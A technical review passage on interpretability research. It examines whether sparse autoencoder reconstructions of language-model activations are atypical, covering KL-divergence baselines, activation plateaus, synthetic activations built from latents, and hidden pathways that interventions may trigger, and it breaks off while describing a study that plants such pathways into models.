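To find a fairer comparison vector, Lee and Heimersheim moved activations a distance $\alpha$ along five kinds of direction, each scaled to length 1. In the table, $x$ is the activation being changed, $x_1$ and $x_2$ are real activations from other tokens, and $g_1$ and $g_2$ are random draws from a normal distribution with the mean and covariance of real activations.

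| Direction | Before scaling | Subtracts the original? |
|---|---|---|
| Isotropic random | $u$ | No |
| Covariance-matched difference | $g_1 - x$ | Yes |
| Covariance-matched mixture | $g_1 - g_2$ | No |
| Real difference | $x_1 - x$ | Yes |
| Real mixture | $x_1 - x_2$ | No |

Earlier work by Heimersheim and Jake Mendel had used the two difference directions. Moving a fraction $t$ of the way from $x$ to $x_1$ gives

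$$x + t\,(x_1 - x) = (1-t)\,x + t\,x_1$$

so the perturbation erases part of the original while it adds something new. At layer 6 of GPT-2 small, two real activations are about 82 units apart on average, and a move of 41 units removes half of everything the original contained. A decoder direction, by contrast, adds one feature and needn't subtract anything, and an SAE's error needn't subtract the whole activation either. Comparing them with a difference direction would make the SAE look gentler than it is. The mixture directions avoid this, and Lee and Heimersheim confirmed that they change the output less than the difference directions at the same length.

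Mixtures may err slightly the other way. SAE reconstructions tend to be shorter than the original activations, so their errors subtract a little of the original. For an SAE with no bias in scale and a squared error equal to 10% of the activations' squared length, about a tenth of the error's squared length comes from the component pointing opposite the original. The mixture baseline has no such component on average, but Gurnee's length control suggests that this part of the SAE error does little harm.

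Lee and Heimersheim repeated Gurnee's comparison with the new baselines on about 2 million tokens. They confirmed that reconstructions change the output far more than isotropic vectors at the same distance, but vectors along the mixture directions had an effect much closer to that of the reconstructions. At layer 6, the covariance-matched mixture had nearly the same average KL divergence as reconstructions from SAEs with a range of L0 values. The match varied considerably at other layers, which they say remains unexplained. Engels and colleagues say the follow-up work shows that the effect disappears under the new baseline. That summary is accurate for layer 6 but too strong for the model as a whole.

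The real and covariance-matched mixtures had almost identical effects. The covariance alone therefore seems to account for most of the difference between an isotropic perturbation and one built from real activations. If $\Sigma$ is that covariance, the quadratic approximation gives a matched vector an expected KL divergence of roughly

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\epsilon^2\, \frac{\mathrm{Tr}(F\Sigma)}{\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma)}$$

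This is the average sensitivity weighted by how much natural activations vary in each direction. It exceeds the isotropic value if the model is more sensitive to directions where its activations vary widely, which appears to be the case in GPT-2.

Because of the weighting, the baseline depends on which tokens are used to compute the covariance. If the sample includes massive activations, the dominant direction that Delisle and Tan found will receive most of the weight, and the baseline will test little besides that direction. Anyone who repeats the comparison on another model should remove the dominant direction first, or at least report the results with and without it.

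An SAE and a baseline can also have the same average KL divergence but differ in how it is spread across tokens. If the SAE causes a KL divergence of 1 on a tenth of the tokens and none on the rest, its average is 0.1, the same as if the baseline causes 0.1 on every token. Lee and Heimersheim acknowledge that they relied mainly on means, and that the ranking of directions was less clear for individual tokens. Gurnee found this kind of unevenness in a test with 500 samples per token, so repeating the test with covariance-matched vectors would show whether the very damaging reconstructions are still exceptional.

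Lee and Heimersheim also extended each SAE's error beyond its actual length. For ordinary SAEs, the KL divergence stayed low at first and then rose steadily, much as it did along the covariance-matched mixture. Among these SAEs, those with a lower L0 had more damaging error directions. End-to-end SAEs, which are trained to match the model's output instead of the activation, had quite different curves.

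### What the error contains

Isotropic noise is also a poor model of SAE error because SAE error depends heavily on the activation, and isotropic noise doesn't. Engels and colleagues measured this dependence for Gemma Scope and for Llama Scope, a similar collection for Llama 3.1 8B, using linear regressions fitted on 150,000 activations and tested on another 97,000.

One regression predicted the squared length of the error from the activation. For SAEs of different widths and sparsities, it explained between 70% and 95% of the variation in that squared length, though less in the first and last few layers. Simple properties such as the activation's length, the number of active latents and the model's loss on the token were much weaker predictors. Larger and smaller SAEs also reconstructed largely the same tokens poorly.

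A second regression predicted the error vector itself:

$$x - \hat{x} = Bx + r$$

The matrix $B$ gives the linear part of the error, and $r$ is the nonlinear remainder. The linear part explained between 15% and 72% of the error's variance, with lower values for wider SAEs and those with more active latents. Shrinkage alone can't account for the linear part, because it would make the predicted error point almost exactly along the activation, and the cosine similarity between them was only about 0.5.

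A linear error can make reconstructions atypical in opposite ways. If an SAE halves every value along some direction, its error is linear and its reconstructions vary too little there. A tilted decoder direction, as in the earlier example, also makes a linear error, but it adds variation along an axis where natural activations have almost none. Predictability alone doesn't distinguish these cases, but comparing the spread of $x$ and $\hat{x}$ along the directions involved would.

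The nonlinear part seems to contain fewer features that a better SAE could learn. When Engels and colleagues trained a separate SAE on each part, the one for the nonlinear part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear part, and its latents were about five percentage points less interpretable. Choosing the latents with a slower, more thorough search and the same decoder lowered the total unexplained variance by 3–5% but barely changed the nonlinear part.

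The earlier test, which added each part back to the reconstruction, nevertheless showed that both harm the model roughly in proportion to their size. If anything, the linear part mattered slightly more than expected. The nonlinear part is more likely to cause a strange displacement that the model can't handle, so its ordinary effect is mild evidence against such a displacement. It is only mild because adding back either part also restores information, and the experiment can't separate that effect from the effect of removing a strange displacement.

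### Losses on newer models and SAEs

Substituting reconstructions still measurably worsens the model's predictions. Delisle and Tan's SAEs raised the cross-entropy loss by 0.080 nats on Gemma-2-9B, 0.089 on Llama-3.1-8B, 0.115 on Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.238 on Pythia-6.9B. Perplexity therefore rose by 8% to 27%. The SAEs were small, with four latents per dimension and 5 million training activations. Letting the dominant direction bypass the SAE reduced the damage by up to 44% at the same number of active latents, so part of the damage came from how the SAEs handled massive activations.

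Larger SAEs score well on normalised measures. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) trained SAEs with 65,536 latents on 500 million tokens at layer 18 of Qwen3-8B. On SAEBench, they scored 0.991–0.993 for cross-entropy and 0.984–0.985 for KL divergence, where 1 means that substitution doesn't change the output. These scores have the same weakness as loss recovered. If replacing the activation with zeros would raise the loss by 10 nats, a score of 0.992 means that substituting the reconstruction still raises it by 0.08 nats, similar to Delisle and Tan's result on Gemma.

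How much a substituted reconstruction raises the loss depends on where in the model it is inserted. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) evaluated SAEs for Google's Gemma 3 models. SAEs on the residual stream consistently raised the loss more than those on attention or feedforward outputs, although they left a similar share of variance unexplained. This fits Gurnee's finding of a smaller gap for attention SAEs. The residual stream carries everything the model has computed so far, while a single component contributes only a fraction of it. If that contribution is a tenth as long as the stream, the same proportional error is also a tenth as long.

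The pattern doesn't always hold. He et al. found that SAEs on Qwen3-4B's residual stream and feedforward outputs preserved the model's performance better than those on its attention outputs. In the middle layers, the feedforward SAEs did so even though they explained notably less variance.

Circuit analysis can require substitutions at several layers at once. *ReSAE* (2026) replaced activations at four layers of Pythia-1.4B, and its best SAEs raised the loss from 2.260 to 2.398. Each SAE received the original activation rather than one altered by earlier substitutions, so this result doesn't measure how well the SAEs reconstruct altered activations. The ReSAE variant explained less variance than ordinary SAEs at every sparsity level but raised the loss less under these conditions.

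An SAE can score better on explained variance yet raise the model's loss more, simply because explained variance measures errors relative to the activations' total variance. *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees*, a small research log, compared SAEs with eight active latents in the middle layers of two Pythia models. Explained variance was 81% for the 70-million-parameter model and 96% for the 410-million-parameter one, but substituting the reconstructions raised their losses by 66% and 77%, respectively. The larger model's activations had about 18 times the total variance, which made its errors look small by comparison, but its errors were larger relative to the activations' length.

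Longer training also reduced the loss increases. With 32 active latents and ten times as much training data, they fell from 27% to 10% for the smaller model and from 29% to 8% for the larger, so the larger model now had the smaller increase. A high substitution loss may therefore reflect an undertrained SAE more than the difficulty of decomposing the model's activations.

Loss and KL divergence can even move in opposite directions. If the next tokens in a text followed the model's own probabilities $p$, the average rise in loss would equal the KL divergence exactly:

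$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\big[\log p(y) - \log q(y)\big] = \mathrm{KL}(p \,\Vert\, q)$$

The original model doesn't predict real text perfectly, so a substitution can correct some of its mistakes. *ScopeSAE* (2026) describes an SAE that discards parts of the activation unrelated to predicting the next token. Substituting its reconstructions lowered the loss below that of the unmodified model, but their KL divergence was about 4.5 times that of a TopK SAE with the same number of active latents. The paper interprets the higher KL divergence as sharper prediction rather than damage. But anyone studying what the original model computes would still need to explain why the predictions changed, even if they improved.

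A small effect on the output is also weak evidence that an SAE has found the right features. Korznikov and colleagues found that SAEs with the soft-frozen decoders described earlier matched and sometimes beat fully trained ReLU SAEs on loss and KL divergence. Completely frozen decoders and encoders did only modestly worse.

Accuracy on question-answering benchmarks is a coarser measure, because it can change only when the model chooses a different answer. *Line of Sight* (2025) replaced all the image tokens in a vision-language model with reconstructions and reported only a slight drop on three such benchmarks. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that researchers have not adequately measured the effect on generated text, where an early change can alter everything that follows.

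These newer results measure the damage but don't compare it with the damage from another vector at the same distance, so they can't show whether Lee and Heimersheim's finding holds beyond GPT-2 small. The open problems McDougall and colleagues list for their new collection include how much SAEs miss and how much this matters in practice.

### What a change in output implies about typicality

Gurnee's ratio shows that SAE errors lie in directions to which the model is unusually sensitive. It doesn't show that the reconstructions are off-manifold, because substituting another natural activation can change the output just as much. For example, moving the full distance along one of Lee and Heimersheim's real difference directions turns one natural activation into another. This changes the output more on average than an equally long move along a real mixture direction, which generally doesn't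 end at a natural activation. The output changes because the new activation carries information about different text.

An SAE can lose information in the same way. If a text mentions Paris but the SAE's code records only that it mentions a city, the model will predict the next words less well, even if the decoded vector is one the model could have produced for another city.

A small change in output does not prove that a reconstruction is typical either. The reconstruction can leave the natural range along directions that the model ignores, and because of activation plateaus, small errors may have little effect on the output even in directions that the model uses.

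If reconstructions and the covariance-matched baseline produce equal KL divergences, the two kinds of error do similar damage, but this does not make the reconstructions typical, because the baseline vectors are atypical too. Adding independent perturbations to activations increases their total variance. In the evenly spread example with 4,096 dimensions, perturbations with 10% of the natural variance raise the average squared length to 4.5 standard deviations above the natural average, while reconstructions with the same squared error fall 4.5 standard deviations below it.

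To separate the effect of lost information from that of atypicality, a researcher would need a comparison vector that lacks the same information as the reconstruction but is natural. For each token, they could look for another natural activation with nearly the same SAE code, or generate one with a model such as Luo and colleagues' diffusion model. This vector would typically be farther from the original activation than the reconstruction is, with about twice the squared error if the decoder returns conditional means. If the reconstruction still changed the output more, despite being closer, atypicality would be a more likely explanation for the difference than lost information.

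## How the model responds around natural, reconstructed and synthetic activations

When replacing an activation with its reconstruction changes a model's output, the cause may be lost information rather than an atypical vector. One way to check whether the reconstruction is atypical is to change it slightly and see how the later layers respond. If they damp the change as they do around natural activations, the model responds to the reconstruction much as it does to its own activations, whatever information the reconstruction carries. An activation from another sentence should pass this test even though it is far from the original activation.

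### Plateaus around natural activations

In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Stefan Heimersheim and Jake Mendel (2024) ran GPT-2 small on ten-token pieces of web text and altered the last token's activation after the first of the model's twelve layers. They started from either a natural activation or a random vector drawn from a distribution with the same mean and covariance as natural activations. They then rotated the vector in a random direction, kept its length fixed and measured the KL divergence between the model's outputs before and after the rotation. Around natural activations, the output barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees, while around random vectors it began to change immediately. The later layers therefore respond to something in natural activations that the mean and covariance don't capture.

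They were testing the prediction that a model with overlapping features suppresses small interference. One commenter on the post objected that plateaus don't require superposition, because a model that predicts well must give similar outputs for similar inputs but need not be equally stable around vectors it never produces. Heimersheim agreed that the results don't show whether superposition is the cause, but pointed out that the objection doesn't explain how the model achieves this stability. When he made the changes at the last layer instead, natural and random vectors behaved alike, so the stability must come from the layers in between. The dispute matters less for judging reconstructions, because both explanations predict plateaus around natural activations and neither gives a reason to expect them around arbitrary vectors.

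*Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* examines what lies between two plateaus by moving the last token's activation in a straight line from its value for one prompt to its value for another. For two prompts that began "The house at the end of the street was" and ended in "very" and "in", the final activation hardly changed at first, then jumped, then hardly changed again. For two prompts that differed only in their last word, "mist" or "dust", it changed steadily, which suggests that both activations lay in the same region. Across 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts, the jump was steeper in larger models. The paper reports similar results for GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but not for Gemma.

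A path between unrelated prompts typically crossed only one boundary, so the regions must be large and contain many vectors that the model never produces. A plateau around a reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that the reconstruction is typical, but a plateau much narrower than those around natural activations is better evidence that it is atypical.

### How far plateaus extend along decoder directions

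Plateaus are wider in some directions than in others, and Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested whether candidate feature directions, including SAE decoder directions, are special in this respect. They rotated 30 natural activations at an early layer and measured the median response at the second-to-last layer. For each pair of directions, they recorded the angles $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ at which each direction alone pushed the response past a threshold. They then repeated this for mixtures of the two. If the angle $\varphi$ sets the proportions of a mixture and $\alpha_\varphi$ is the angle at which that mixture crosses the threshold, the exponent $p$ that they fitted satisfies

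$$\frac{1}{(\sin\alpha_\varphi)^p} = \left(\frac{\cos\varphi}{\sin\alpha_1}\right)^p + \left(\frac{\sin\varphi}{\sin\alpha_2}\right)^p$$

If $p = 2$, a mixture of two directions leaves the plateau at the same distance as either direction alone, after adjusting for their different sensitivities. If $p$ is larger, the mixture has to go further to leave it, so the model is more sensitive to the separate directions than to their combinations. One would expect this if the separate directions were features and the model suppressed interference between them.

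On Gemma-2-9B, the average exponent was 2.42 for contrastive directions, which are differences between the average activations for two matched sets of prompts, such as sentences about "he" and "she". SAE decoder directions averaged 2.28, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.14 to 2.47. Random directions, principal components and averaged differences between unrelated activations all gave 2.03 to 2.05. The SAE effect is small in absolute terms, because with $p = 2.28$ an activation has to move only about 4% further along an equal mixture of two equally sensitive directions than along either one alone.

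The SAE directions came from the 33 most active latents of one Gemma Scope SAE, which has about 16,000 latents and reads layer 2 of Gemma-2-9B. The contrastive result held on five other models, but Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim did not test SAE directions on those models or rarer latents on any model. The exponent shows that the model is somewhat more sensitive to common decoder directions than to mixtures of them. Because every rotation started from a natural activation, the exponent does not show whether a sum of decoder directions is itself a natural activation.

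If the formula extends to many perpendicular, equally sensitive directions, a reconstruction error spread evenly over 50 of them could be about 27% longer than an error along one before it left the plateau. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also mention that plateaus could come from a mechanism that returns slightly off-manifold vectors to the manifold. In that case, a reconstruction could be off-manifold where the researcher inserts it and still do little harm.

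### Building activations out of latents

A more direct test is to build new activations from latents and see whether the model responds to them normally. Giglemiani and colleagues did this at the same layer of GPT-2 small, using ten-token prompts and SAEs from the public collection that Gurnee used. Natural activations that these SAEs reconstructed well had about 21 active latents. The largest latent made up about half of the latents' total size, and the next largest about a tenth.

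They encoded a natural activation, replaced every active latent with a different one that took over its value, and decoded the result. They had three recipes for choosing the replacements:

- **Random latents:** any latents from the dictionary.
- **Sparsity-matched:** for each latent, one of the ten that fire about as often.
- **Structured:** for the largest latent, one that fires about as often and whose decoder direction has a cosine similarity of about 0.42 with the original's, the average similarity between two natural activations measured from the SAE's offset. Each remaining latent gives way to one that is as similar to the new largest latent as the old one was to the old largest.

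None of the recipes took into account which latents fire together on real text.

In the sensitivity test, Giglemiani and colleagues started from a natural activation and moved towards a target in 100 steps of 0.5 units. They recorded the step at which the final layer's activation was changing fastest. They made 1,000 runs for each type of target and used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic to compare the distribution of these steps with the distribution for natural targets. The KS statistic is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, so it is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. For two independent sets of 1,000 runs from the same distribution, it would be below about 0.06 in 95% of cases.

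They also ran a version with relative steps, each covering 1% of the distance to the target. The table combines their results, including those for SAE reconstructions of natural targets.

| Target | Average step of fastest change | KS, fixed steps | KS, relative steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural activation | 41.1 | 0 | 0 |
| SAE reconstruction | 41.5 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| Structured | 43.5 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
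| Sparsity-matched | 49.6 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| Random latents | 51.3 | 0.39 | 0.19 |
| Random draw, natural mean and covariance | 52.5 | 0.45 | 0.62 |

With fixed steps, the structured recipe comes much closer to natural behaviour than the other two. Giglemiani and colleagues conclude that a natural activation is more than a "bag of SAE latents", because the relationships between the latents matter. But a fixed step covers a smaller share of the path when the target is farther away, which delays the change, and the structured recipe's targets are closer to the starting activation, partly because it requires the two largest latents to be similar. With relative steps, the structured recipe loses most of its advantage, and random latents score slightly better than the two more careful recipes, although the paper's text describes them as worse. The sensitivity test is therefore poor evidence that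 the structured recipe captures what makes a combination natural.

In the plateau test, Giglemiani and colleagues instead started from each type of vector, moved towards a random draw and recorded the step at which the final activation had shifted by 20 units. Natural activations had the widest plateaus. Plateaus around structured activations were about as wide as those around random draws, which use no latents, and plateaus around sparsity-matched activations were narrower. So neither the structured nor the sparsity-matched recipe reproduced natural plateaus.

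### Reconstructing and recombining

These failures might occur because the SAE's decoder, which produces every synthetic activation, outputs unnatural vectors. To check this, Giglemiani and colleagues repeated the sensitivity test in an appendix, using ordinary reconstructions as targets. With fixed steps, the results were almost identical to those for natural targets, with a KS statistic of 0.02. They also report that reconstructions have plateaus around them, but don't give the widths. They conclude that SAE error contributes minimally to the failures and that the choice of latents causes most of the difference.

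The same decoder seems to give natural-looking results when the latents come from encoding a real activation, but not when they are set by a recipe. This fits the earlier argument that the encoder seldom produces the unrealistic combinations of latents that the decoder accepts. Giglemiani and colleagues replaced all the latents, whereas most experiments that edit latents change only a few, so a typical edit probably falls between an ordinary reconstruction and a fully synthetic activation.

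The KS statistic of 0.02 makes the evidence about reconstructions look stronger than it is, because a reconstruction could pass both tests just by being close to its original. Natural activations at this layer are 40 units apart on average, which places them roughly 28 units from their mean. If the SAE explained 95% of the variance, its error would be about 6 units long. An error of that size changes the direction of a 40-unit path by at most about 9 degrees, so the test would give similar results for almost any target that close to a natural activation.

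The plateaus around reconstructions could also be due to their closeness to the original activations. When Giglemiani and colleagues moved natural activations towards random draws, the response stayed roughly proportional to the distance moved for about 15 units on average. A vector 6 units from its original would normally still be inside the original's plateau, whether or not the SAE's latents were meaningful. This explanation doesn't apply to the synthetic activations, because the recipes didn't keep them near any natural activation.

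Two controls would separate the effect of closeness to the original activation from the effect of which latents are combined. First, a researcher could add a covariance-matched perturbation, with the same length as the SAE's error, to the original and measure the plateau around the result. If this plateau were as wide as the one around the reconstruction, closeness alone would explain the result. Second, they could swap only a few small latents, so that the recombined vector stayed as close to the original as the reconstruction is. If its plateau were still clearly narrower than the reconstruction's, the combination of latents would matter apart from closeness.

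The KS statistic of 0.11 with relative steps is too large to be chance, though the difference is small. The fastest change came 53.3% of the way to a reconstruction, compared with 51.6% of the way to a natural target. Giglemiani and colleagues attribute the delay to lost information. Dividing the average step by the average percentage suggests that the paths were about 39.8 units long to natural targets and 38.9 to reconstructions. This would put the reconstructions about 2% closer to the starting points, as contraction towards the mean would cause. Most of the delay could therefore come from reconstructions being too short, with little change in how the model responds to them.

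### Subtracting the original activation

The sensitivity test also uses difference directions, which subtract part of the starting activation. When Lee and Heimersheim replaced them with mixture directions, the gap between natural and covariance-matched directions nearly disappeared. Heimersheim has since added a note to the 2024 post saying he is less confident in its finding that models are especially sensitive to moves towards natural activations.

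Subtraction affects every row of the table, but with relative steps each path removes the same fraction of the starting activation, such as 30% after 30 steps, whatever the target. The gap between natural targets and random draws is even larger in that version, 0.62 against 0.45, so unequal subtraction can't be the whole explanation. Subtraction may still be necessary for the gap to appear. As the starting activation fades, a natural target can take over its role at about the halfway point, but a random draw contains nothing coherent for the later layers to respond to. If so, the test measures how readily a target displaces a weakened original. That is related to whether the target is natural, but it makes the KS statistic a poor measure of distance from the manifold.

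The objection mostly doesn't apply to the plateau test. The test's paths also subtract part of the starting vector, but they do so for natural, synthetic and random starting points alike. The test compares starting points, so it doesn't depend on one kind of direction subtracting more than another. A smaller problem is that the share of the starting vector each step removes depends on how far the starting point is from the random draw. Another is that the threshold of 20 units is absolute, so a vector that produces larger final-layer activations could cross it sooner even if its relative response were normal.

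Heimersheim and Mendel's version avoids most of these problems when comparing natural activations with random draws. Rotating a vector by 20 degrees shrinks its component along the original direction by only 6%, and they measured the change in the output probabilities as well as in the final activation. Nobody appears to have applied their version to reconstructions or to synthetic activations built from latents.

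### Evidence from larger models

Giglemiani and colleagues tested one early layer of a small model and changed only the last token of short prompts. At an early layer, the activation probably depends mainly on the current token, so combining latents may be harder or easier in the middle of a large model, where activations carry more context.

The difference between natural activations and random draws also appears in larger models. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) studied Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*. They rotated activations through a full circle at constant length, passed each point through one or more layers and measured how the outputs changed. In many experiments they removed the preceding text, leaving only the beginning-of-sequence token.

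One of Finlayson and colleagues' measures is norm growth, the length of the vector after a layer divided by its length before. Natural activations generally grow a little at each layer, but random draws with the same mean and covariance shrink at many layers. The researchers report how often a natural activation has higher norm growth than a random draw, where guessing would give 0.5. At the best layer of each model, the figure was 0.983 for Llama, 0.997 for OLMo and 0.965 for Qwen. The figure varied widely between layers, and in the last layers tested it fell to 0.555 for Llama and 0.478 for Qwen, so a researcher would have to check that the measure worked at the chosen layer before using it on reconstructions.

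Plateaus alone were less informative. When Finlayson and colleagues measured how quickly a single layer's output changed as they rotated its input, natural activations and random draws gave similar results, and both lay on plateaus, where sensitivity is low. The two differed when the researchers rotated one activation into another and followed the effect through several layers. Two natural activations usually had a barrier of high sensitivity between them, while two random draws tended to share one plateau. The height of this barrier separated natural pairs from random ones with scores of 0.938 to 0.984. If the same holds for GPT-2, plateaus around reconstructions would be weak evidence that they resemble natural activations, and the width of the plateaus and the barriers between them would be more informative.

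Finlayson and colleagues didn't test SAE reconstructions, but norm growth would be easy to measure on them, since it is a single number per vector. A researcher would first have to rescale each reconstruction to the length of the original activation, because shrinkage could hide the lower growth that marks an unnatural vector. Llama's layers normalise their input, so what they add depends little on the input's length, and a shorter vector grows by a larger factor. If a layer adds a perpendicular vector half as long as the original activation, the activation grows by a factor of 1.118, while a reconstruction 10% shorter would grow by a factor of 1.144 from the same addition.

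As synthetic activations passed through more layers, their norm growth approached that of natural activations, which Finlayson and colleagues interpret as error correction. An unnatural reconstruction might therefore look normal by the final layers, so researchers should also measure the response soon after inserting it. The correction may not restore the original activation. The vector could end up in a region that corresponds to different text, and the model would then continue normally from the wrong information.

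## When an off-manifold activation misleads, and whether distance reveals it

Researchers can't tell whether a reconstruction will spoil an experiment just from knowing that it is atypical, because a large departure from the natural range can have little effect on the model, while a small one can activate part of the network that ordinary text never uses. Grant and colleagues analysed when a departure misleads. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) reports a large test of whether distance from the natural activations predicts when this happens.

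### Harmless and pernicious departures

Grant and colleagues regard a departure as harmless to many claims if the later computation ignores it. In the simplest case, the next layer multiplies the activation $h$ by a matrix $W$, and the error $v$ satisfies $Wv = 0$. Then $W(h+v) = Wh$, however long $v$ is. They extend the idea to any later computation $\psi$ and any set of activations $X$ by defining the behavioural null-space:

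$$\mathcal{N}(\psi, X) = \{\, v : \psi(x+v) = \psi(x) \ \text{for all } x \in X \,\}$$

An activation can also be unnatural but harmless if later layers use only the sign of some value in it. If that value is always 1 or 2 on one kind of text, changing it to 5 produces an activation that never occurs on such text, but the output stays the same.

A departure from the manifold is pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway that influences the output. A departure can also cause a dormant change, which has no visible effect in the contexts the researcher tests but alters the output in others.

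Whether a departure does harm depends on what the researcher claims. An error that leaves the final output unchanged may still alter an intermediate layer, which matters to someone studying that layer, but a hidden pathway is no problem for someone who only wants to control the output. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) describes a steering vector that makes a Llama model translate English into Spanish. The vector was 26 times as long as the typical natural difference in activations between a prompt that demonstrates the task correctly and one with scrambled examples. Adding it at one layer achieved 82% of the effect of copying the correct prompt's activations into that layer and every later one. Copying the natural activation into that layer alone achieved less than 2%. The vector therefore controls the output, but this doesn't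 show that it recreates the state Llama normally uses.

### A circuit with a hidden pathway

Grant and colleagues illustrate a hidden pathway with a circuit that feeds four numbers into three units and adds up their outputs:

$$\begin{aligned} g_1 &= \mathrm{ReLU}(0.75\,h_1 + 0.25\,h_2 + 0.5\,h_4 - 0.5) \\ g_2 &= \mathrm{ReLU}(h_2 - 0.5) \\ g_3 &= \mathrm{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4) \\ s &= g_1 + g_2 + g_3 \end{aligned}$$

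A positive score $s$ means class A. Each class has two natural activations. To turn a B activation into an A, the researcher adds the difference between the class averages, $[0.5, 0.5, 0, -0.5]$.

| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural A: [1, 0, 1, 0] | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Natural A: [0, 1, 1, 0] | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Natural B: [0, 0, 1, 0] | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
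| Natural B: [0, 0, 1, 1] | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B, patched: [0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5] | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B, patched: [0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5] | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both patches succeed because they make the score positive. The first works entirely through unit 3, which is inactive on all four natural activations, so we can't learn from its success how the circuit normally recognises class A. The second works through unit 1, which also responds to a natural A activation. Distance doesn't distinguish the patches, because each patched activation lies 0.87 from the nearest natural one.

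As a check, Grant and colleagues project the patched activations onto the line segment between the two natural A activations. This turns off unit 3, and the score drops to zero, which they take as confirmation that the departure caused the original effect. The check is weaker evidence than that, because both patched activations project to the midpoint $[0.5, 0.5, 1, 0]$, where units 1 and 2 are also off. The second patch therefore fails the check too, although it never used a hidden pathway.

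### The same circuit with a reconstruction

The following example applies this circuit to an SAE reconstruction, which Grant and colleagues did not do. Suppose an SAE encodes the natural activation $[1, 0, 1, 0]$ and decodes it as $[1, 0, 0.8, 0]$. The squared error is 0.04, or 2% of the activation's squared length. Unit 3 now receives $1 - 0.8 = 0.2$ and switches on, raising the score from 0.25 to 0.45. Two other errors of the same length have quite different effects.

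| Decoded vector | Error length | Unit 1 | Unit 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [1, 0, 1, 0] (exact) | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| [1, 0, 0.8, 0] | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.45 |
| [1, 0, 1.2, 0] | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| [0.86, 0, 0.86, 0] | 0.2 | 0.14 | 0 | 0.14 |

Of the three imperfect reconstructions, one activates a hidden pathway, one changes nothing, and the third, which is too short, weakens the natural pathway. All three are equally far from their original, which is also the nearest natural activation, so neither squared error nor nearest-neighbour distance can distinguish them.

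The example is deliberately fragile, because unit 3 receives exactly zero from both natural A activations and any error in the wrong direction switches it on. If unit 3 subtracted 0.3 from its input, as units 1 and 2 subtract 0.5, the reconstruction $[1, 0, 0.8, 0]$ would not activate it. How often reconstructions activate hidden pathways in a real model therefore depends on how far below threshold the inputs to silent units stay on natural activations, and on whether SAE errors push those inputs towards the thresholds.

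The same reconstruction can also cause a dormant change. Grant and colleagues extend the circuit to choose among three classes. Class A's score is the sum of units 1 and 2 plus half of unit 3, class B's is always 0.25, and class C's is unit 3 plus a context value $c$, minus 1. Ties go to A. With the original activation, the circuit chooses C only when $c$ exceeds 1.25. With $[1, 0, 0.8, 0]$, it chooses C when $c$ exceeds 1.15. A researcher who tested contexts only up to $c = 1$ would see no change in the chosen class, but at $c = 1.2$ the reconstruction changes the choice to C.

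Grant and colleagues suggest a procedure for detecting harmful departures. A researcher fits a flat patch through the nearest natural activations of the same class, takes the part $v$ of the altered activation that lies outside the patch, and adds $v$ to many other natural activations. They call $v$ harmful if any output changes by more than a chosen tolerance. This works in the circuit, where adding $[0, 0, -0.2, 0]$ raises the scores of both A activations by 0.2 and adding $[0, 0, 0.2, 0]$ changes no score. But the procedure can miss a dormant change if the evaluation set lacks a context in which that change affects the output.

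### Are there hidden pathways in trained models?

Grant and colleagues built their circuit by hand. The idea that interventions might activate such pathways in real language models goes back to Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*. They studied interventions that copy an activation's value along a single direction from one prompt to another. Their worrying case is a direction that combines two unrelated ones:

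$$\mathbf{v}_{\text{illusory}} = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\big(\mathbf{v}_{\text{disconnected}} + \mathbf{v}_{\text{dormant}}\big)$$

The prompts differ along the disconnected direction, which has no effect on later layers. The dormant direction could change the output, but its value is the same on both prompts. If the prompts differ by 4 units along the disconnected direction, copying the value along the combined direction from one prompt to the other moves the activation by 2 units along each of the two directions. The change along the dormant direction can then make the model give the expected answer, even though the prompts do not naturally differ along that direction.

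Makelov and colleagues report such directions inside GPT-2's feedforward layers, on a task where the model must identify which of two people receives something. They expect the problem to be common in feedforward layers but rarer in the residual stream, where most of the SAEs discussed above operate.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". Makelov and colleagues' test compares the effect of copying along the whole direction with that of copying along only the part that the next layer reads. Wu and colleagues apply it to a three-unit network where everyone agrees which unit carries the signal, and the correct direction loses 80% of its effect when only that part is copied. They also find the GPT-2 evidence weak, because the directions learned in its feedforward layers produced the expected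 answer at most 4.2% of the time, while the model itself solves the task 91.6% of the time. They think convincing real examples would reveal latent structure in the model rather than a flaw in the method.

Neither side could settle how often successful interventions use hidden pathways, because nobody knows the true mechanism behind each success in an ordinary model.

### Planting pathways with known effects

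In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Beiming Liu and Minjie Chen avoid this problem by adding hidden pathways to existing models. They used GPT-2 small (124 million parameters), Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. One task is subject–verb agreement, where the model continues "The keys near the cabinet" with "are" or "is". The other is pronoun gender, where it continues "The king from Paris said that" with "he" or "she".

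Each planted unit reads the input $\tilde{x}$ of a feedforward layer two or four layers after the intervention:

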